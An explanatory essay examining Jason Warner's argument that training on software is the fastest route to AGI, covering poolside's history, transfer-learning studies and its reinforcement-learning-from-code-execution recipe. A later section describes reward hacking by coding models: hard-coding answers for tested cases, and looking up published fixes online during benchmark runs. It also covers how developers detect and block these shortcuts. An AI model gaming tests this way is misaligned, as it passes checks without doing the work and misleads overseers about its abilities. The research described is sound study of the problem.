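# Jason Warner's argument that software generation is the most direct road to AGI

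## What Warner claimed, from poolside's launch in 2023 to late 2025

Jason Warner is an American software executive who ran technology at GitHub, the site where millions of programmers store and share their code. In 2023 he and Eiso Kant founded poolside, a company that builds AI models for software development. Warner argues that software offers a faster and cheaper way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than general-purpose chatbots do. He holds that an AI must learn to plan and reason to build software well, and that those abilities should then carry over to other work. He has worded this argument differently over the years, and the versions do not all make the same claim.

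AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Poolside and its rivals build large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code. The basic training task is next-token prediction, in which the model predicts the next fragment of a passage from the text before it. A fragment may be a word, part of a word or a bracket. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model can write fluent prose and plausible code, but the procedure doesn't check whether the prose is true or the program runs.

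In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Poolside scores attempts by running the model's code, and calls this reinforcement learning from code execution feedback.

### From GitHub to poolside

Warner began programming at about 17, during a high-school placement at an IBM office in Connecticut, as he recalled in August 2024 on Dare to Disrupt, a podcast about Penn State alumni. He studied computer science at Penn State, joined a video-streaming startup that failed, and worked for about a year in a division of Enron. He later worked at Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and led engineering at Heroku, a service for running web applications. According to Contrary Research, he was at Heroku from 2014 to 2017 and at GitHub until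 2021, when he became an investor at Redpoint Ventures.

His best-known credential is GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests the next lines of a program as a developer types. Warner says that he incubated it, but he shares the credit. In *AGI*, a talk he and Kant gave to software engineers, he named Nat Friedman and Oege de Moor among the people he worked with (Kant and Warner, 2025). Warner now says he was GitHub's chief technology officer, but according to the talk's published notes, GitHub's own material from the time gives his title as senior vice president of technology.

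Warner met Kant in 2017 when he tried to buy Kant's company, source{d}, which already had working code completion. Kant declined, and the two became friends. Accounts differ on when they began to think about AGI. According to Newcomer's *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million*, the launch interview from 2023, the idea for the company came while they were recording a podcast about leadership. In the 2025 talk, Warner said that ChatGPT and the AI company Anthropic had brought them back in 2022 to the question of a startup. A press release from Poolside (2024) traces the start to a vision they shared in 2017 of bringing AGI to the world through software development. That looks like hindsight, because Warner said on Dare to Disrupt that in 2017 he wanted to turn GitHub into a complete development platform "infused by intelligence", a product plan that does not require AGI.

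### "Narrow AGI"

Poolside started with $26 million, including $20 million from Redpoint. "We are going after narrow AGI through software and code," Warner told Newcomer. He said OpenAI was the only competitor he thought about. He was aiming for a model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

Although the G in AGI stands for general, "narrow AGI" is best read as human-level ability within one field. That reading fits the short company profile on Redpoint's *Poolside* page, which gives the goal as "AGI for software creation". A company could reach that goal without building anything most people would call AGI. So the 2023 quotation alone describes a goal in software and leaves open whether reaching it would help with anything else.

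Poolside went further in a statement that Jon Krohn read to Warner on the SuperDataScience podcast in early 2024. It said that humanity's path to AGI lies in "building for specific capabilities instead of a general purpose approach". When Krohn asked him to explain, Warner gave his fullest statement of the claim in his own words. He began cautiously, saying that software was "at least as viable" a place to start, but then called it "a more viable, probably a faster cheaper, path", because building software takes planning and reasoning and because the world has so much code to learn from.

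Warner also compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a Toyota Camry, a good family car that developers were using to haul hay. He said poolside was building a pickup truck, which he called "general special purpose", meaning it was made for heavy work but could do most of what the car does. Even at this stage, he did not have a code-only system in mind.

Shortly afterwards, Warner added a caveat that he has repeated less often, that AGI was "likely not going to come from this wave" of AI. He expected a different architecture at some point, with language models as one part of it. If that is right, software is the place to start, but today's models will not reach AGI, and the "faster cheaper" comparison applies only to the early part of the work.

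### The concession of August 2024

Warner made his argument most carefully in an interview with Guy Podjarny for AI Native Dev, *From building CoPilot as GitHub CTO to building a code foundation model*, which Podjarny's company, Tessl, published on 20 August 2024. Podjarny asked what separated poolside from a company like OpenAI. Warner replied that with infinite computing power, energy and data, "the general purpose model is the way to go", and every laboratory would be building the same thing. He said poolside had chosen software because those resources are limited, so a focused effort gets better results.

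This makes the claim an economic one. Code is the better route for a company that cannot afford to train on everything at full scale, and the advantage shrinks as a rival's budget grows. Warner accepted this. He said that the more focused of two similarly sized models does better, but that no amount of focus would make a model the size of GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, as capable as a future GPT-5. He said he would be "dead wrong" to think that focus was all that mattered.

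He was bolder the same month on Dare to Disrupt, where he called software "more important than general purpose". He said people had the relation backwards when they expected general-purpose AI to take over software, because AI for software would eventually prove more useful for general purposes. He attached no condition about budgets. Taken alone, this interview suggests that Warner considered software the better road in principle, while the Podjarny interview suggests that he considered it the better bet for a startup. The second position is easier to defend, and he spent more time explaining it.

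### First, or fastest?

Warner also framed the claim as a prediction about which abilities AI would gain first. He told Podjarny that human-level reasoning and planning "will emerge in the domain of software first". In October 2024, Poolside's announcement of a $500 million funding round quoted him as saying that software development would be "the first broad capability where AI will reach and surpass human-level intelligence".

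Warner moves between claiming that AI will surpass people at programming first and claiming that programming is a route to AGI, without marking the change. The first claim could be true without supporting the second. AI might surpass people at programming before anything else simply because a computer can check programs so easily, and still be no closer to doing the work of a lawyer or a biologist. The October 2024 quotation would then be true without supporting his argument about AGI.

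Poolside's founders, Warner and Kant, make the claim most plainly in a statement they both signed, *Poolside's journey to AGI*. They write that "the fastest path to AGI is by mastering software development", by which they mean long projects with many steps, and that "Mastering software generalizes to being able to think and reason and plan." The statement is undated, but Air Street Press described the company's belief in nearly the same terms in November 2024, in the introduction to its interview with Kant, *There is no scaling wall*. The founders describe themselves as "not software only" and set out three steps: first help developers, then let anyone build software, and finally extend the abilities "beyond software to all other fields".

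The phrase "most direct" is often attached to the argument but seems to come from other people. Krohn, the host of one interview, told listeners that code "could be the shortest path" to AGI, but this was in his own summary after the conversation had ended. Chain of Thought's own description of *First Code, Then AGI*, its joint interview with the founders, uses the phrase "a direct and robust pathway". Warner's own comparisons are about speed, cost and viability. "Direct" also describes the plan rather poorly, since two of its three steps are building and selling tools for making software, and the general abilities come last.

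### From coding to knowledge work

By mid-2025 poolside had raised $626 million, which was little compared with the budgets of its largest rivals. Konrad (2025) reported in *'Alien Intelligence'* that both founders still believed they could win the race to AGI, though they now thought it was more or less closed to new competitors. Kant was hopeful because "it only takes one breakthrough to turn the tables on everyone."

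In November 2025 Warner and Kant presented poolside at the AI Engineer conference, with Warner on stage and Kant joining from California. Warner opened by saying that the company existed "to close the gap between models and human intelligence. That's literally it." That description no longer mentioned software. He still argued that next-token prediction had been a breakthrough but "needed to be paired with reinforcement learning".

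The demonstration was still about code. Poolside's agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, converted a database from the old programming language Ada to the newer Rust, and Kant ran the result to check that it could store and return a record. Kant then asked the model for a poem about the changes and told the audience that poolside's models were capable "in lots of areas of knowledge work". Fifteen months earlier, Warner had told Podjarny that the model could write a song or a poem but that poolside would neither market nor tune it for that. Now Warner joked about sending his wife love letters that the model had written. He hoped to supply models to Harvey and Writer, whose products are not for coding, as well as to coding tools such as Cursor and Replit. Kant said that more than 40,000 new Nvidia chips would go towards software and other long projects in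 knowledge work.

The founders had already planned to reach other fields in their third step, and Warner had never said that a model built for software would be useless elsewhere. But the goal had changed from "narrow AGI" to human intelligence, and work outside software, once the last stage of the plan, was now part of the product. The founders did not show that the wider skills had come from learning to code. Warner said in 2024 that half of poolside's training data was ordinary language. A model trained on that mixture would be able to write poems whether or not programming had taught it to reason.

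The company's technical approach changed much less. From 2023 onwards, poolside trained its own models from scratch, made software the main domain for training and relied on reinforcement learning. Kant said at the conference that combining reinforcement learning with language models had felt contrarian in the company's first 18 months but no longer did.

### His definition and his timeline

At a Fortune conference in London in May 2025, Warner defined AGI as the point "when an AI can basically do the equivalent information work for a person". He quickly added that this did not mean replacing the person, and he counted the language model and the software around it as one system. Pringle (2025) reports in *Every young worker can have an 'infinitely patient, senior' leader* that he thought AGI in this sense could arrive within three years, or by about May 2028.

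That is a modest bar by the standards of the field. It leaves out physical work and does not require a single model that can learn any subject unaided. In their joint statement, Warner and Kant describe a larger goal, neural networks that can learn "anything and everything at human skill level and beyond", and give the timescale as "our life-time". The difference between the two targets may also partly explain why Warner's three-year forecast differs from his view in early 2024, when he did not expect the current wave of AI to reach AGI at all.

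A shorter timeline sometimes attributed to Warner is Kant's. In a customer profile from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Kant predicts that the gap between human and machine abilities will "close dramatically" in 18 to 36 months. Warner replies only that anyone who believed this would work on nothing else.

### What he says about the dangers

Warner said on Dare to Disrupt that "the Terminator scenario with AI," in which machines turn on people, "is not a real one." He gave no argument for this and turned to two harms he did consider real. The first was the many AI-driven accounts that stir up hostility on Twitter, where most readers don't know they are dealing with bots. The second was the effect on work. He expected jobs to "change dramatically" and thought programmers would survive the change, but that people who spend their days clicking buttons in someone else's business software would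 lose that occupation. In London the following year, he said employers could use AI either to get more from their staff or to cut them, and that he preferred the first because it offered more growth.

This is a thin treatment of control from someone who expects AI to surpass people at software, and who in 2024 thought autonomous software was a couple of years away. Warner is more concrete about customers. Poolside had spent the year before the November 2025 talk working with government and defence organisations, and he told the conference that nobody in those settings can give an agent a data source and let it do as it likes; it needs the right permissions. He clearly takes the misbehaviour of a single agent seriously, as an engineering problem.

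In August 2026 the founders changed their plans in connection with a $6 billion deal that gave Nvidia a licence to poolside's model-building software. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* describes the deal.

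## Why software is supposed to stand in for general reasoning

Warner gave most of his argument in about four minutes of the SuperDataScience interview in early 2024. It has five premises:

1. Building software takes planning, understanding and reasoning, and the builder has to hold a large structure in mind.
2. Language models improve faster when joined to something structured.
3. Of all the structured domains, code has the most data.
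4. Software sells, so a company can pay for its own research on the way to AGI.
5. Ability gained on software carries over to other work.

Warner never quite stated the fifth premise in that interview, but the founders do in their joint statement, where they claim that mastering software "generalizes". The conclusion about AGI depends on this premise, because the other four lead only to a very good coding model and a company that can cover its costs.

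A proxy task is one that researchers choose because doing it well seems to require, and so should build, some wider ability. Mathematics has long been a proxy task in AI because its problems are well posed and its answers are easy to check. Warner and Kant choose software as theirs. The idea appears in the title of Newcomer's *Software as the Shortcut to AGI* (2025), a recording of Kant at a London conference. Kant put it less strongly on a World Economic Forum podcast, where he said that poolside's path to AGI meant focusing first on writing code and building software.

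### The first four premises

To explain what software demands, Warner asked listeners to think of the best developers they had met. He said such people can hold a program in their heads, look at it from different angles, and move between the details and the whole, changing a few things while keeping it all working. He concluded that the job takes more than predicting the next token, and that models would need larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

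This is a fair description of good programmers, but it covers only the skills people need to write software. People also need to plan to play chess well, yet chess programs overtook the world champions without becoming able to plan anything else. An AI could likewise write good software with a narrower set of skills than a person uses.

To support the second premise, Warner cited "the geometric one from DeepMind", which Krohn, the host, identified as AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry's language model proposes an extra point or line for a geometry diagram, and a separate deduction program uses fixed rules to work out what follows. If that doesn't complete the proof, the language model proposes another. Warner took this as a sign that language models "married with effectively some structured elements" reach intelligence more quickly.

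The AlphaGeometry example supports less than Warner's argument needs. Its structured element is a separate program that works alongside the language model while it solves a problem, whereas Poolside hopes that a model will learn general reasoning from training on code and retain it when there is no code to run and no checker. AlphaGeometry also does only geometry, so it is good evidence that a reliable checker helps a language model within one field, but it provides no evidence that the improvement carries over to other fields.

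Warner treated physics and computer science as parts of mathematics. He said all three fields are structured, but computer science has far more recorded material. Krohn added that OpenAI had needed people to create hundreds of thousands of solution steps for maths questions, whereas code already exists in bulk and can be run.

Warner himself gave a reason to discount this advantage when he pointed out in 2025 that records of human work omit the thinking between input and output. A code repository holds the finished program and a history of changes, but few of the false starts and the reasons behind them. A model would need these to learn reasoning by imitation. Poolside's remedy is reinforcement learning on code that runs. Existing human code also matters less once a laboratory can generate its own training problems. DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry on computer-generated proofs, and Kant told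 the Newcomer audience that poolside also made heavy use of synthetic data.

Warner's fourth premise is that the market for software is effectively unlimited, and that sales could let poolside "self-fund" its pursuit of AGI "to a degree", without relying on large institutions for billions of dollars. That would make the route affordable, but it wouldn't show that software generation leads to AGI. In practice, poolside still relied on investors.

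### The sedan and the truck

Warner's comparison of GPT-4 to a sedan and poolside's model to a pickup truck fits awkwardly with his argument that software generation is the most direct road to AGI. He said Anthropic was building another sedan, the Honda Accord, that open-source models might be the Hyundai Sonata, and that other types, such as a minivan, would follow within a couple of years. Buyers would pick the vehicle that suited the job. That is a sensible case for a specialised product, but it gives no reason to expect a model to become good at everything by getting better at software.

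Warner dealt with this difficulty by making the truck in his analogy fairly general. He contrasted it with a dump truck, which does one job, and said that trucks and sedans "might converge" eventually. He thought small code-only models made sense only for code completion. Poolside, he said, "looks like OpenAI, just oriented towards a very specific domain". Kant's account of the training data fits this. He told The Information that a general-purpose model might have more knowledge of butterfly anatomy, but that poolside's model would have more knowledge of science, technology, engineering and maths. The founders said they had trained it on maths, physics and research papers as well as code.

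This eases the tension, but it also means that poolside was never testing whether code by itself leads to general ability.

Warner hedged the claim further by calling the route "at least as viable" and saying that this wave of models would probably not reach AGI. He expected language models to become the "policy" in a later architecture, the part that chooses what to do, and said this was closer to "Jan's thinking". He presumably meant Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was well known for doubting that language models would lead to human-level AI.

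### What code does in pretraining

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. Three claims about transfer from code are easily confused: that training on code helps general ability, that it is enough to produce general ability, and that it is the fastest way to get there. Researchers can show that code helps by adding it to a model's training and testing the model on other tasks. To show that code is enough, they have to train a model on little else. To show that it is fastest, they have to compare it with an alternative given the same budget.

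Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, work that first appeared in 2024, tested the first two claims for pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained 64 models with between 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In one set of runs they changed only the share of code in the data, from none to all of it:

| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language, against no code | World knowledge, against no code |
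|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% better | 3.4% worse |
| 75% | about level with the 25% mix | 31% worse |
| 100% | 18.3% worse | 86% worse |

Including code in the training data improved reasoning, but training on code alone made reasoning worse and caused world knowledge to collapse. The loss of world knowledge is unsurprising, since a model can't learn geography from source files. The fall in reasoning is more damaging to the idea that code suffices, because training on code is supposed to improve reasoning.

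Another of their experiments gives Warner more support. They trained a model on only code for the first half of its training and then mostly on text, and it beat a text-only model by 8.8% on reasoning in ordinary language. A model that started on an even mixture of code and text gained almost as much, 8.2%, and did better on world knowledge. Poolside's plan calls for roughly the same order, code first and then text, although poolside mixed the two from the beginning.

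These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a benefit at 2.8 billion parameters may not persist at a trillion. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) also varied the share of code under controlled conditions, and their results support the general pattern. More code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks with formally structured output, but it could harm performance on purely linguistic tasks and tasks that need facts.

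### What reinforcement learning on code does elsewhere

Poolside expects more from reinforcement learning than from pretraining, and the most favourable result for that view comes from Meta. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a finished general model with 70 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning only on fixing reported problems in real software projects. They scored each fix by its similarity to the one the human developers had accepted, so nobody had to run the code. The model got better at five kinds of task outside this training. Three were still programming, but the other two were mathematics and general language understanding. A second model, which learned by imitating worked examples that included the same kind of fixes, got worse on average.

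Reinforcement learning and imitation also differ in their effects when models are trained on mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that were strong at maths and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other domains. They then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems in different ways. Reinforcement learning raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 42.6 to 57.7, on programming from 29.7 to 40.6 and on questions about a conversation from 10.0 to 28.2. When the model instead imitated a stronger model's long worked solutions, its science score rose nearly as much, but its programming score fell to 21.9 and its conversation score to 1.7. Poolside therefore seems right to prefer reinforcement learning if the aim is for skills to transfer.

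In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested how far skills learned in one domain spread to others. They trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with reinforcement learning, using 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time. The models improved at maths, code and science whichever domain the examples came from. Their scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and a domain called simulation barely changed unless they had trained on examples from that domain.

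In the simulation tasks, a model must work out what a piece of code will output, or what input it must have had, without running it. This is close to what Warner meant by holding a program in one's head, and training models to write code barely improved their performance on these tasks. Cheng, Hao and their co-authors suspect that performance in maths, code and science improves so easily because the base model's pretraining included so much of them, and that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has. They concluded that training across domains "alone is not sufficient" for general, complex reasoning.

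They also found that pushing harder within one domain can lower performance outside it. Compared with training on all the maths problems, training on only the more difficult ones raised the score on a competition exam from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on a test of short Python functions from 82.3 to 73.1. The founders' argument is about mastering software, which presumably takes a great deal of training on hard problems.

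Results for professional work are worse. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and fell by 3.19 points outside them. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its training domain and lost 23 outside it. To rule out differences in training method, the team then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on maths improved code and training on code improved maths, but neither improved law, finance or medicine. Those fields are among the most important if AGI means doing a person's information work, as Warner defined it in 2025. The copies had only 1.5 billion parameters, though, and a larger model might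 have more knowledge to draw on.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer an explanation for this patchiness. They picture a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, with reinforcement learning mainly changing which strategies it prefers. Take a new task, and let $M$ be the strategies that work on it, $S$ the strategies that training favoured most on similar problems, and $\pi_0$ the original model's probability of choosing each. In their idealised version, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works is

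$$\pi_{RL}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

The chance is 1 if everything that training favoured also works on the new task, and 0 if nothing does, in which case the model gets worse at something it could do before. On this account, training on code helps a model with legal work only to the extent that the strategies coding rewards also solve legal problems.

Their experiments are at least consistent with this. After training on 48,000 maths problems, a Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, though about one answer in eight followed a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved its coding but brought no general improvement elsewhere. Training on the same maths problems also changed the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model (Google's open family) in opposite directions on many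 other tasks, so a clear success with one model is weak evidence about how another will respond.

### Is code special?

Even if training on code improves other abilities, code isn't special if other kinds of training help as much. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that they do. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning on maths questions or general web questions, almost none of which involved programming, and scores on writing short Python functions rose by 24.4 and 25.7 points. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four domains added about 20 points on a standard maths test, but logic and puzzle skills needed their own training data.

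In direct comparisons, training on maths has tended to transfer to other subjects better than training on code. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on maths made the models better at picking code, but training on code did little for maths. The researchers attribute this partly to a noisier training signal for code, because the tests that check programs miss some bugs and fail some correct programs. *ROSS* (2026) trained models on selected parts of their own earlier attempts. Training on maths improved every score the researchers measured outside that subject, while training on code left outside scores roughly unchanged overall, with a drop on one maths exam and gains on two others.

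Most of these experiments use short problems, and Warner and Kant could fairly object that they mean long projects with many steps. The kind of coding does matter. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that practice on short scripts did not transfer well even to fixing issues in whole repositories, and that practice on longer pieces of work transferred better. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a trillion-parameter coding model on 1,700 realistic software tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 points. From the model's working, they judged that it had learned "a way of finishing work": meeting every requirement, testing properly and not breaking what already worked. Those habits would be useful in almost any office, but all six benchmarks tested coding, so the study can't show that the habits carry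 over to work outside software.

Members of the same team, at the data company Surge AI, had already run the experiment in the other direction. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars, but no software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing issues in real repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and wrote about a quarter as many new lines. This was only one run on one model, and the company has an interest in showing that such data is valuable. Still, the result supports the general idea that long, checkable work teaches a model to plan and verify, and is evidence against the idea that the work has to be software.

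None of these experiments settles whether code is the fastest way to general reasoning. Ritchie and colleagues did not compare their office tasks with an equal amount of software training, and they acknowledge this gap. The six-domain study comes closer, because each domain supplied the same number of examples. Training on a mixture of all six did as well as or better than training on the target domain alone. But the mixture had six times as much data as any single domain, so the study doesn't show which training produces the most general ability from a given amount of data.

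## How running code trains a model, and what poolside built with it

Poolside trains its model on software through reinforcement learning from code execution feedback, which Warner outlined on SuperDataScience in early 2024. The company held about 50,000 good real-world projects out of the model's initial training data for this later stage. A project's history is a series of commits, each recording one change, and poolside made those old commits runnable. For each task, it then had the code, the tests, and an issue describing the problem in ordinary language.

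Training works roughly like this:

1. The system restores a project to its state before a known fix and gives the model the issue.
2. The model writes a change to the code.
3. The system applies the change and runs the tests.
4. The result becomes a score.
5. The training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well, and the loop starts again.

By 2026 poolside had automated the supply of tasks. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with about 236,000 public commits and kept between 30,000 and 60,000 as tasks. It kept a task only if the human programmer's fix passed the tests and an empty answer failed them. Without the second check, a model could earn full marks with an empty answer.

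OpenAI had made a different kind of score famous, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. People are slow and expensive, and they may prefer an answer that only looks right over a correct one. A computer can run tests millions of times at little cost. But tests don't measure whether code is readable or does what the customer had in mind, and Warner said poolside would also use human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that models trained heavily on checkable rewards still use a lot of human feedback.

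### One bug, eight attempts

The numbers in this example are invented. A model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and three pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average is 3/8, or 0.375. The training software weights each attempt by its distance from that average:

$$\text{pass: } 1 - 0.375 = +0.625 \qquad \text{fail: } 0 - 0.375 = -0.375$$

Training then makes what the model wrote in the passing attempts more likely and what it wrote in the failing ones less likely. A passing attempt counts for more when fewer attempts pass. Its weight would have been 0.875 if it were the only one of the eight to pass, compared with 0.125 if seven had passed. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

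Poolside's own formula compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts, and longer attempts count for more in that average:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{\sum_{m \ne k} n_m R_m}{\sum_{m \ne k} n_m}$$

Here $A_k$ is the weight for attempt $k$, $R_k$ is its reward, and $n_m$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $m$. If all eight attempts are equally long, a passing attempt gets a weight of 1 − 2/7, or +0.714, and a failing one gets 0 − 3/7, or −0.429.

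Every token in an attempt gets the same basic weight, so training on a successful attempt also makes its mistakes more likely. Poolside corrects for this slightly by taking 0.05 off the tokens of any step where a tool call failed. An attempt that is malformed or gives up too early gets a reward of −0.1. Only passing the tests (or, for maths problems, reaching the right number) earns a positive reward.

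Because the model learns nothing from a task if the outcome is always the same, poolside drops tasks that the model always or never solves. It picks from the rest in proportion to how often the model fails them. Kant told the Newcomer audience that synthetic tasks present the same difficulty, since they have to be hard but not impossible.

### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Suppose the bug makes an online shop charge the wrong postage, and the tests check orders of $20, $50 and $120. One of the three passing attempts leaves the faulty calculation in place and adds a special rule for each of those amounts that returns the correct postage. The shop still charges the wrong postage on orders of any other amount, but the attempt scores 1 and gets the same +0.625 as the two real fixes.

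If the tests had caught the fake, only two attempts would have passed and the average would have been 0.25. The real fixes would have had a weight of +0.75 and the fake −0.25. Because the fake passed, training makes it more likely in future and reinforces the real fixes less.

Researchers call this reward hacking. Poolside hides the tests from the model, which makes special-casing harder, but models find other shortcuts. Shetty and Jain (2025) studied a benchmark in which models try to make real programs run faster and found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed.

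Looking up the answer is another shortcut. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had found the published fix instead of working one out, usually on the web and sometimes in the project's history. When Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

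Poolside had the same problem with its latest model. *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports that early in post-training, Poolside's checks flagged fewer than 2% of the model's attempts at evaluation tasks. Later they flagged more than half of its attempts at the SWE-bench family of tests. Poolside found that the model had been researching the problems online, finding the original fixes and applying them. Poolside reasonably regards this as good behaviour in a working coding agent. But it is a problem for Warner's argument, which relies on coding to build the ability to reason, because a fix the model looked up passes the same tests as one it worked out.

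Developers mostly respond by blocking the shortcuts. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving a project's history to a hidden folder and blocking access to GitHub, and warns that these fixes may be incomplete. Poolside blocks parts of the network during reinforcement learning. For its evaluations, Poolside also told the model not to use solutions found online, which brought the rate back below 2% on most tests.

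Another approach is to have a second model read the attempts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming tasks in which an agent can easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files. A model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of such cheating, and extra hidden tests helped only slightly. Poolside uses this kind of judge, along with human reviewers, to check its evaluation runs.

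### The rest of the recipe

Reinforcement learning is the last stage of poolside's training and comes after pretraining. The pretraining data for Laguna XS.2, the smaller of the two models in the technical report, was 30.6% raw code, 25.4% synthetic data and text about code, 25.2% web pages and 9.0% maths. Most of the rest was general knowledge, instructions, academic papers and books.

To choose these proportions, poolside trained about 60 small models on different mixtures and used their scores to predict the best mixture. In a trial on a 3-billion-parameter model, the new mixture raised coding scores by 15–54% and a school-level maths score by 41%. Scores on four common-sense tests fell by 0.9–6.8%.

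Poolside's *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*, the launch page for the two models, reports that in the company's experiments coding improved mainly with code, maths with web pages about maths, and scientific knowledge with academic and educational text. This fits poorly with the founders' argument, since each ability came mostly from its own kind of data. However, the experiments covered only pretraining.

Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the model imitates two batches of worked examples. The first is about 40% logic and reasoning, 30% coding and 30% general chat, and the second is mostly coding. Poolside makes about 22% of the second batch non-agent examples so that the model doesn't forget other skills. It also includes maths problems in the reinforcement learning, partly to stop the model's reasoning from getting worse. These precautions are sensible, but a company confident that coding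 builds general reasoning would need them less.

Synthetic data made up about 13% of the pretraining mixture for XS.2. According to a 2025 Air Street Press report, Kant said it made up 20% of poolside's training data and predicted that the share would eventually be closer to 98%. If the 13% and 20% figures measure the same thing, the share has fallen.

### The Model Factory

Poolside built its models with the Model Factory, internal software it later licensed to Nvidia. The company writes every experiment as code in one repository, and the Factory records which data, settings and earlier results went into each model. A researcher can trace a piece of training text back to the document it came from. If someone changes one part of the process, the Factory can rebuild everything that depends on it.

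The Factory has separate components for training models, running them, generating synthetic data and executing code. The code-execution component covers roughly a million repositories. The Factory also compares copies of a model across machines during training, which in one run helped poolside find a single machine that was making arithmetic errors without reporting them.

The main benefit is speed. Poolside took five weeks from the start of XS.2's training to its release. Researchers also use AI agents to design and run experiments. In one case, Laguna S 2.1 spent several hours improving the software that connects poolside's models to their tools, making it 5.2% faster and cutting its memory allocation by about 70%. That is a small example of AI helping to build AI. But the Factory would be just as useful to a company building chatbots, so its success is evidence of good engineering more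 than of a special link between code and AGI.

### How the Laguna models scored

In each Laguna model, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, which makes the model cheaper to run.

| Model | Launched in 2026 | Parameters (active) | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | 28 April | 33 billion (3 billion) | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Laguna M.1 | 28 April | 226 billion (23 billion) | 49.2% | 45.8% |
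| Laguna S 2.1 | 21 July | 118 billion (8 billion) | 59.4% | 70.2% |

Terminal-Bench tests agents on jobs they carry out by typing commands. S 2.1's score comes from a slightly newer version, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The scores for the first two models are from May, when poolside reran its tests. Air Street Press' *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1* also lists an updated small model, XS 2.1, which came out on 2 July.

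In May, poolside compared M.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench, 13 points higher than M.1. M.1 came closer on SWE-bench Verified, an older test, scoring 74.6% to Sonnet's 79.6%. That result deserves less weight because OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had already called the test increasingly contaminated.

By July, S 2.1 was impressive for its size but still well behind the leading models. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench. On DeepSWE, a test with longer tasks, S 2.1 scored 40.4%, far above the 9.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, which has about 14 times as many parameters, but well below the 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between S 2.1 and the leaders fits Warner's concession in 2024 that focus can't make up for every difference in resources.

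Poolside attributes much of S 2.1's improvement to better working habits, such as checking more and not giving up early. Pengming Wang, who co-leads its applied research, said the company had "not necessarily add[ed] more intelligence".

### Scores outside coding

Poolside did publish some scores outside coding for XS.2, but only for the base model, before the imitation and reinforcement learning stages. It compared XS.2 with other base models of similar size:

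| Test | Laguna XS.2 | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.3 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 18.1 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 71.7 | 71.9 | 63.4 | 60.0 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 80.9 | 86.3 | 79.1 | 76.4 |
| Academic and professional subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 53.0 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 47.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 58.8 | 60.0 | 82.9 | 38.9 |

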